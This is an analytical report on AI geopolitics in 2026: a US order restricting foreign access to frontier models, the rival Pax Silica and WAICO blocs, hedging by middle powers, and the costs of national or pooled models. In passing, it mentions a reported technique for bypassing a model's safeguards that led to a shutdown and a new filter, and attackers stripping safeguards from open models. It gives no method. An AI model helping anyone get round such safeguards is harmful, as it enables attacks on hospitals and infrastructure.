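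Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025 a Google system found a serious flaw, known only to attackers, in the widely used database program SQLite, and SQLite's developers repaired it before the attackers could exploit it. A country that loses access to the best models loses some of this protection. Its attackers can still download open models and remove their safeguards. They can also misuse commercial accounts, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did, because an order based on nationality does little to stop a spy who lies about where he lives.

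This argument depends on how much defence needs the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that sorting alerts, choosing which repairs to make first and reviewing code mostly do not need it. The attacks seen so far exploited old problems such as default passwords and outdated software. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with a small budget would almost certainly get more protection by spending on basic security than on training a model. They also admit that much of the evidence on attacks comes from one company describing the misuse of its own product.

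Access to a frontier model matters most when the model can find flaws that older ones miss. Anthropic reported that a preview of Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If that is right, a hospital network in Lyon needs access to the model, or needs someone with access to repair its software, before attackers obtain a similar one. Losing the service for eighteen days may have done little harm, but losing it for a year while open models caught up could do much more. To avoid this, Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to negotiate guarantees of continued access and to keep downloaded models and enough computers to run them.

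They also expect Washington to restrict models again, because the executive order created a process for reviewing new ones and governments tend to reuse tools that have worked. One short episode is not enough evidence to confirm this prediction. China could also restrict access by stopping its companies from publishing their next models.

### The case for restricting access on safety grounds

A government that receives a credible warning about a dangerous model needs a way to stop its use while experts investigate. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours and restore it once the fault is fixed, which is unusual for a dangerous technology. The government has to act before it knows how serious the fault is. If a bypass of the model's safeguards let thousands of people attack hospitals or power stations, waiting for proof could do far more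 harm than an unnecessary shutdown of a few weeks.

Some critics of the June order support this reasoning. Anthropic said in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Christakis points out that European authorities would have faced pressure to act on the same warning, and that Europe has long championed this kind of safety rule. The shutdown also led Anthropic to build a new filter that, it says, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic might have built the filter without an export control, but perhaps not as quickly.

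The order was nevertheless a poor way to reduce the danger. It barred a British engineer protecting a power grid from using Fable but did not bar an American criminal. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the government chose voluntary reviews and then, ten days later, turned to the fastest and least accountable power available. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

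Even a well-designed control would only delay the spread of hacking capabilities, because open models are just months behind the frontier. The delay is useful if defenders use it to repair their software, and they need the restricted model to do that. Project Glasswing gave defenders access first, with public access to come later. The June directive reversed that order for every defender outside the United States.

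Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments publish the grounds on which they will restrict a model and arrange in advance for allied security agencies and infrastructure operators to keep their access. More users would mean more chances for a leak, and Washington would have to trust other governments to vet them. It already accepted some of that risk in June, when it let trusted American organisations share Mythos 5 with their foreign employees.

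## State conduct: the American and Chinese blocs and the countries between them

In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two American models, and two weeks later it signed up new partners for Pax Silica, its AI bloc. China founded a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), in July. Both governments want other countries to build on their technology, but they offer different things in return. A few countries are trying to accept both offers.

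### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed with it, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. Taiwan, Canada and the European Union attended the launch only as guests, NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports, but the EU signed in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", a description that makes more sense if sovereignty means relying less on China than if it means relying less on the United States.

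The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is about 500 words long. Its signatories "encourage", "seek", "intend" and "endeavor", but accept no duty that another member could enforce. It sets out no voting rules, budget or admission procedure. It does not name China, but the signatories agree to coordinate against dumping, overcapacity and "non-market practices", which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technology, which could include export controls.

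The main benefit for members is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Despite this promise, the American directive in June applied to the citizens of all six founding partners.

Without common rules, the real terms depend on separate deals between Washington and each partner. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* considers this "hub-and-spoke" design an advantage because the United States can draw on each partner's strengths. However, each partner must also bargain alone with the strongest member. Carnegie Endowment (2026), which examines India's potential gains from joining, reports that some observers see a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The membership would suit that purpose, since Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands (through the EU) supply much of the world's advanced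 memory and chipmaking equipment.

Pax Silica has also become a coalition on regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a declaration in June 2026 that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI rules. Signatories of the Pax Silica Summit's joint statement also agreed to explore exporting AI systems together and to expand access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

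Physical results have been slower. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, the first project is a 16.2-square-kilometre industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines, which Washington announced as part of Pax Silica in April. In November the Philippine government had not yet signed the framework agreement but expected to by the end of the year. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a campaign against the initiative and a dispute over whether the zone would displace farming and fishing communities.

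### The American programme for exporting complete AI systems

An executive order of July 2025 created a second, more commercial offer, the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. A package includes chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each proposal must name its target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk, but the companies still need any required export licences.

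American officials promoted these exports at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) refers to "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". Buying an American package could give a country more control than renting a model over the internet. If the chips and a copy of the model's weights are on its own soil, they will keep working for some time after a dispute begins. But a developer of closed models may refuse to hand over the weights, and the buyer will eventually need new chips. Buying all the parts together also makes it harder to replace one of them with another country's product.

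### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Caixin Global (2026) also lists Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the agreement had 38 signatories.

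WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica because its members have to approve a treaty. China was the first to do so, as EconoTimes reported on 10 November in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government followed about a week later. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though this date may apply only to Russia's own acceptance.

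China hosts the headquarters and is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the signed text and records who has joined. A host can influence staffing and agendas under any voting system. The voting rules matter most in determining whether a group of smaller members could overrule the host.

The organisation is outside the UN system, although the Russian report describes the UN as the central platform for its work. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. Setting standards can bring commercial power. If 38 countries adopted technical requirements written around Chinese products, American companies would have to adapt theirs or lose sales.

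WAICO has so far mostly recruited members and held meetings. At the organization's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for all countries to have affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China would find it hard to provide this access because it is short of advanced chips itself.

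| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 25 by August 2026 | 38 by November 2026 |
| Legal form | Declaration without enforceable duties, plus separate deals | Treaty that each member has to approve |
| What members hope to get | Investment, advanced technology and a place in the supply chain | Technical help, open models and a say in standards |
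| First results | An industrial zone planned in the Philippines | A summit in Beijing |

### Beijing's openness and its own controls

Chinese officials present WAICO as the open alternative. In July, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo effort and criticised restrictions on chip exports, according to the Italian newspaper La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the organisation as a response to the Global South's calls for more inclusive AI development.

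China's openness in AI applies mainly to models. Sharing them wins China foreign users, and Chinese companies themselves chose to publish the weights, some of which now come with commercial conditions. Beijing is much less open with the things other countries need most, as its rare-earth controls of 2025 showed. Most American chatbots are unavailable in China, and Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

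China also has a practical reason to be welcoming. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out that Beijing has to attract third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. China might demand more of these countries if it secured their support. Still, they can benefit from a self-interested offer, since Beijing cannot take back a model they have downloaded.

### Kazakhstan joins both

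Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, cheap electricity and minerals used in AI hardware. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, travelled to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. According to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, Kazakhstan hopes to gain from both: Pax Silica offers technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain, while WAICO might give it a voice in regional and global standards.

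The United States and China are both investing in Kazakhstan, but it is hard to attribute the money to its membership of either group. Earlier in 2026 the Kazakh government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley", though the full sum may never be spent. Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, but that was before WAICO existed. Kazakhstan's electricity and minerals would probably have attracted both countries anyway. Joining the two groups may have done more to avoid offending either government than to bring in new money.

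According to AsiaOne, the State Department has since said that no country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica if it is also "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision of "super intelligence". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as a general name for AI. The word "substantively" would let Washington overlook a signature in Shanghai but object if Kazakhstan adopted Chinese standards for its data centres.

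The United States could penalise Kazakhstan by refusing export licences for Nvidia's chips, which would be hard to replace because Huawei makes too few of its own. A quarrel with China would also harm Kazakhstan, since the two countries share a long border and China is a major investor. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, says that "everyone is hedging" but calls her country's position "very precarious".

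Singapore could test the American rule more severely. It is a founding member of Pax Silica and says it is considering joining WAICO. If it joined, Washington would have to penalise one of its original partners or accept that countries can belong to both. Indonesia, which is already in WAICO, also wants to work with both sides and "choose the best system", according to Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council.

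### The Emirates and American data centres

The United Arab Emirates committed itself to American hardware before either bloc existed. G42, its main AI company, began removing Chinese equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies before receiving a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. The following year, the American and Emirati governments announced the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported in May 2025 that under the preliminary terms, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

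G42 has continued to adapt to American demands. In February 2026 it announced an assurance framework designed for Pax Silica's compliance requirements, according to Middle East AI News. G42 and the investment company MGX then joined the official Emirati delegation to the June summit, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). A headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* says Washington relaxed its chip restrictions for the Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. If Washington did so because of that support, access to chips has become a reward for military help as well as for protecting technology.

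The Emirates have therefore secured a much more definite supply of chips than Kazakhstan, but in exchange have given up much of their freedom to buy Chinese hardware. If the preliminary terms hold, American companies will also control most of the computing power. The Emirati government has some leverage because it controls the land and electricity, but it could not easily fill the buildings with other chips.

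Gulf states depend on Washington for hardware but have kept some choice in software. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain, which has a deal for Nvidia chips, unveiled a platform built on an open Chinese model. If Washington restricted American models again, these states could go on using the Chinese models they have already downloaded.

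### Which way researchers were moving

Signing a declaration commits a government to little, so membership lists are weak evidence of alignment. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, looked instead at whom scientists work with and cite. They took almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from the open database OpenAlex, and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, they built one network linking countries by co-authorship and another linking them by citations.

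Raw counts would mislead, because large countries collaborate more with everyone. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those were 5 percent of Italy's international collaborations and 15 percent of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated 500 random versions of each year's network, keeping each country's average number of partners and total volume of collaborations or citations the same. They then calculated how far each real link differed from chance:

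z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If two countries were expected to write 100 joint papers by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, and they wrote 150, *z* would be 2.5. A collaboration counts as significant when *z* is above 2.

Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. American and Chinese researchers wrote more joint papers over time, but the increase was smaller than expected from their growing output, and the shortfall grew from 2000 onwards.

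Gallo and colleagues also grouped the 30 most productive countries by how their ties changed between 2000 and 2021. Setting these groups beside the blocs of 2026 shows how little the two match:

| Research ties moved | Countries | Bloc in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | Britain, Germany | Britain founded Pax Silica, and Germany's EU signed later |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel | Japan and Israel founded Pax Silica |
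| Towards China | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others | Australia founded Pax Silica, Brazil and Russia founded WAICO |
| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan | Singapore and South Korea founded Pax Silica, and India joined later |

Of America's six founding partners, only Britain was moving towards the United States alone. The study is therefore better evidence that the two leaders are moving further apart than that the world is dividing neatly into two camps.

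The groups show the direction of change, not which tie is stronger. India moved away from the United States but still had significant collaboration with it. Australia's place is uncertain because it moves towards both powers when the researchers correct their random model for extra variation. The data end before the American chip controls of 2022, so they cannot show how scientists responded to those controls. They also miss most unpublished work inside frontier companies.

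### The direct channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also negotiate over AI without other countries. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November.

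The two governments use different names for the talks. Washington says both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about AI beyond human control.

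In November, shortly before Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States to join WAICO. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, he wrote in the *People's Daily* that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. China had nothing to lose by making the invitation. If Washington accepted, it would legitimise an organisation that the State Department treats as a rival, and if it refused, Beijing could present the United States as the side rejecting cooperation.

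Agreements between two governments are usually the quickest to reach. The United States and China have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute by the customs count, and their companies build nearly all frontier models. Biden and Xi settled their nuclear statement at a single meeting, whereas UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and produced no treaty in their first ten years.

Other countries would have to live with an agreement between the United States and China that they had no part in making. The two might settle their dispute in ways that hurt others, as European manufacturers had reason to fear during the 2025 rare-earth negotiations. A deal limiting frontier AI would also need cooperation from the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines, and it would weaken if a third country caught up.

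This objection matters more for some subjects than others. An incident channel lets one government tell the other that a runaway AI system, rather than its armed forces, is attacking a network. The channel needs only two participants at first, and other countries benefit if it prevents a war. The objection is stronger for rules about who may buy chips or use the best models, because the countries those rules would bind are the ones excluded.

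### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every government has a seat, created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence without prescribing policy. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can give orders to AI developers.

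Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel in February 2026. The other 117 votes, including those of China and most American allies, were in favour. Countries that follow the United States on chips thus do not always follow it on global governance.

The panel could help a government that has no laboratory of its own and distrusts American and Chinese claims about what their models can do. It would be little help in an emergency, when a direct line between capitals could work within minutes. The two approaches are compatible, since Washington and Beijing could share with the panel what they learn from incidents. American opposition makes such sharing less likely for now.

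### Two suppliers, many hedgers

The suppliers' conduct looks bipolar because only the United States and China are assembling large AI blocs around their own technology. The State Department wants partners to treat membership in the American bloc as exclusive. Most other governments are hedging, but some have kept far more real choice than others.

Signing up with both blocs is the weakest form of hedging, because it works only until one side objects. A better test of hedging is whether a country could move its hospitals or ministries to another supplier if the first one cut it off. By that standard, the Gulf states' use of Chinese models on American chips is a more substantial hedge than Kazakhstan's membership in both blocs, although it gives them no second source of hardware.

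Hedging also does not make a country a pole. Kazakhstan can play two suppliers against each other, but neither supplier has to plan around Kazakhstan's choices the way it plans around the other's. Kazakhstan would quickly have less room to hedge if Washington made export licences for Nvidia's chips conditional on leaving WAICO.

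## State conduct: attempts to build AI power outside the two leaders

On 20 January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together, because countries with no say in decisions are exploited by those that make them. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers, the mostly American companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The European Council on Foreign Relations soon proposed that the EU start a club of AI middle powers with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

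ECFR hoped that Europeans would look for partners at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, the first global AI summit in the Global South. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration there on sharing the benefits of AI. India, the host, joined the American bloc Pax Silica the same week.

Middle powers have since made some commitments to each other. In Montréal on 30 October, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future", which the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) describes as a common space for prosperity and economic security. The EU is admitting Canada to EuroHPC, which coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers (The Brussels Times, *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*). The two sides also promised to cooperate on cloud services, computing capacity and AI models.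 The final text left out associate EU membership for Canada, which Germany reportedly opposed (Anews, *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense*, 2026). Some Canadian foreign-policy experts had wanted a broader Middle Power Charter, which Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) compares to the Atlantic Charter of 1941.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counted

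Most of the money has gone into national programmes. The think tank CNAS tracks these programmes, their disclosed funding and their foreign partners in its Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report its main findings. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of disclosed investment. About 70 percent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, so more than half of all projects probably involve an American partner. The index concludes that countries building data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on another part of the American supply chain.

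Disclosed investment is a poor measure of capability. The Emirates' reported $148 billion since early 2024 includes money spent abroad. A stake in an American data centre gives its owner income and perhaps some influence, but no chips at home. Governments that publish less about their spending also look less ambitious than they are. The figures on partners are more informative, because they show that few "sovereign" projects are free of foreign companies.

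Governments outside the two leaders have tried four main strategies: training national models, buying compute, holding a chokepoint and regulating access to a large market.

### National models in France and South Korea

France's main AI developer, Mistral, raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025. The Dutch company ASML provided 1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder. The American developer Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, more than 30 times as much. France has plenty of nuclear electricity, and Mistral is a partner in a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, but the other partners include the American chip company Nvidia and the Emirati investment company MGX.

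Mistral's models remain behind the frontier, but the company has had more success selling to customers who want a developer outside American jurisdiction, including the French armed forces. France now has a domestic alternative for sensitive work, although it runs on American chips.

In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to compete to build national models, with support worth about $390 million. It planned to eliminate the weakest every six months until two remained. The target was 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the government eliminated two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen in its model, although the rules required teams to train their own.

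Alibaba could not have switched off that component, because Naver already had the weights, so the rule did little to secure South Korea's supply of AI. It makes more sense as a way to ensure that Korean engineers learn to train every part of a model, which would matter if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models. The programme's funding is modest for that purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, about ten times the programme's support for all five teams.

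### Public computers in the United Kingdom

Britain considered building a national AI model but decided against it. *Against Comparative Advantage*, written by someone who worked on the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, reports that the team concluded "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The government bought computers instead, and Britain's public computing capacity for AI research grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second) in roughly a year. Most of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine that opened in Bristol in July 2025.

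The 21 exaFLOPS figure for Isambard-AI is for low-precision arithmetic and assumes that the chips can skip many of the calculations. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that is around 0.03 percent of its AI compute. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, Isambard-AI could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's R1 in three weeks, but would need about five years for xAI's Grok 3.

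Britain's Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and that Colossus 2 has around 550,000 chips. Britain's public computers are useful for academic research, for testing other developers' models and for running finished ones, but not for training a competitive model. Industrial electricity in Europe also costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. Chatham House expects that energy could become the main limit on AI by 2030, which would favour the Gulf states, with their cheap fuel, and cool countries such as Canada, Sweden and Finland.

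Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for Britain, and advises governments to review foreign takeovers of AI companies and block some of them. Blocking this sale would have kept DeepMind British, but the company might then have lacked the computing power that Google paid for.

### The Netherlands and ASML

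ASML spent more than 6 billion euros over 17 years developing its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Its total sales were about 33 billion euros in 2025, a much better commercial result than any national model has produced.

The political results are weaker. The Dutch government controls ASML's export licences, but it has mainly used them to keep advanced machines from China, as Washington wanted. When the American directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Dutch users lost access along with everyone else. A threat to withhold ASML's machines would have worked too slowly to restore access.

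The Netherlands has also experienced retaliation. In autumn 2025 it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, car makers ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. ASML's machines are far harder to replace than Nexperia's chips, but the affair showed how quickly a larger country can hurt a small one through a different supply chain.

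### The EU's market and the rules of twenty jurisdictions

Governments can also gain influence over AI through regulation, which does not depend on electricity supply. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

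The EU has the most influence over AI models elsewhere when its rules require developers to change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe both sides of the debate over how far EU rules spread. When the EU passed its data-protection law, companies had to rebuild their databases, and many kept the European standard everywhere because running two systems made no sense. AI rules can be cheaper to confine to Europe, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for European customers. Rules that require safety measures in the model itself are the hardest for developers to accept, but they are also harder to confine to Europe. Making a separate European version would be expensive, so the whole world might get the safer one.

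Schwab and colleagues also surveyed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals, and recorded provisions in four areas: assessing risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. If they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area, they recorded that too.

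Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one in each. Prohibitions dealt with how people use AI nearly four times as often as with what a system can do, so most apply only once someone misuses it. Almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on their findings. These counts suggest that most middle powers can observe frontier models but have few means of controlling them. However, the counts don't measure how much any rule changes behaviour, and one enforceable European duty may matter more than dozens of strategy documents.

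Even the EU's main threat, keeping a company out of its market, is of little use in a dispute about losing access to American models. The EU cannot make Washington let the company sell in Europe.

### Why the sceptics doubt national frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier AI independently. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, large power connections take years to build, and money alone cannot buy the leading laboratories' experience. They accept that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always match the previous year's models.

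A simple calculation shows how much such a follower would have to spend. Halving every eight months makes compute 2.8 times as productive each year. If the largest runs also use 4.5 times as much compute each year, the frontier advances by a factor of about 12.7. A developer with the same methods but only a fraction *f* of the leader's compute would then be behind by

lag in years = log(1/f) / log(12.7).

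The formula gives a lag of 11 months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and 22 months for one with a hundredth. DeepSeek did far better than this with R1, so the formula may overestimate the lag for a skilful follower, though it underestimates it for a new project that still has to learn the leaders' methods. The follower's compute must grow as fast as the leader's to keep the lag from widening. With a fixed budget, the follower would fall about six months further behind every year.

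A rich country may be able to afford to stay a year behind the frontier, which is a different project from matching it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the frontier premium, meaning how much more valuable the best models are than those a year behind. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that in hacking, financial trading and other direct contests, no model short of the best may be good enough, because the opponent's model sets the standard. This is a strong argument for having access to the best models in a few fields, but a much weaker one for hospitals or tax offices, which don't compete against anyone's AI.

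Leicht worries more about protectionism. A government that has paid for a national model will want customers for it, so it tells public bodies to buy local and then puts up barriers to American products. Firms that have to use worse AI become less competitive, and they ask for protection too. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries successfully, but Leicht points out that their economies were growing faster than the rest of the world, whereas most middle powers now have ageing populations and slower growth.

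*Against Comparative Advantage* cites South Korean steel as a counterexample. In the 1960s, the World Bank advised South Korea against building a large steelworks. South Korea founded POSCO anyway, and it became one of the most efficient steelmakers in the world. The example suggests that engineers can learn quickly, but AI models don't stay competitive for decades as steelworks do.

A government could avoid most of the danger by using a domestic model only for sensitive work and letting firms buy whatever is best. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends something close to this, with domestic models below the frontier and several contracts for access to the best foreign ones. Sceptics and supporters of national models therefore disagree less than it seems, unless the supporters insist on making the whole economy use them.

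### Pooling and its price

Supporters of cooperation largely accept that no middle power can match the leaders alone. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful choice by acting together, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a joint frontier project. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats pooling as one of four options:

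- **Specialise** in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has.
- **Align** with one superpower, as the Emirates have.
- **Share** money, computers and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do.
- **Hedge** by combining suppliers, as Japan does with American chips and cloud services and Japanese-language models of its own.

Chatham House expects sharing to work best among countries that face the same threats, trust each other and can enforce joint decisions. It suggests small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may find this easier than the EU does. Hedging takes a lot of technical skill, and a country that mixes American, Chinese and European products may arouse suspicion in all three places.

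The best argument for pooling is that the countries involved could afford it. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a competitive frontier model would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. The initial $125 billion a year is about 0.4 percent of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht admits that sceptics, himself included, had dismissed such a project too readily.

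It would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Leicht thinks would be hard to find. Based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a 100,000-chip cluster, the chips would cost $90 billion to $150 billion and need roughly 4 to 5.5 gigawatts of power. Their capacity would equal about 7 million H100s, a third of the world's total at the end of 2025.

Leicht still expects that the project won't happen, and his most persuasive reason is the American response. Washington could refuse to license the chips. It could also cut the project off from American coding agents, which do much of the work in frontier laboratories, and retaliate on trade, intelligence or Ukraine. Finance ministries would also have to borrow for a venture with no clear customers.

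*The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, suggests that middle powers first pool their supply-chain chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to American models. This would cost far less than training a frontier model and would require similar political commitment. Forethought goes further and argues that the allies need a credible alternative to the United States, which could only be China. They would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to Beijing if Washington denied them frontier AI.

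Governments have so far moved toward the United States instead. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with the United States on 15 November 2026, and that the European Commission would follow within days. Of the seven members ECFR proposed for a middle-power club, only Canada would then be outside the agreement. A signatory could still join such a club, but signing makes a threat to supply China hard to believe.

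ECFR's club would be easier to start if its members began by sharing research and computers, since this doesn't require confronting Washington. The club could also offer a third supplier to poorer countries, which usually have to choose between American and Chinese products. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should lead more of this cooperation and that other middle powers increasingly see the need for it.

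### Open-weight models as insurance

For most countries, the cheapest protection against losing a foreign service is to download an open model and run it at home. Woodward and Rogoyski list what a state without frontier capability could afford:

| What the country controls | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers running open or licensed models for government and infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdrawing its model |
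| Data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and regulators | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by global companies |
| Testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

No government can recall a stored copy of an open model, but the copy will not improve. If open models are four months behind the frontier today and developers stop publishing them, a country relying on its last download will be 16 months behind after a year. Leicht already sees Chinese companies moving away from open releases.

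The United States could weaken the hedge as well. Woodward and Rogoyski recount reports from July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued publicly that defenders need open models too. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly argued the opposite. A restriction on American cloud companies would cut off a ministry that rented a Chinese model from one of them, but not a ministry that ran a copy on its own machines.

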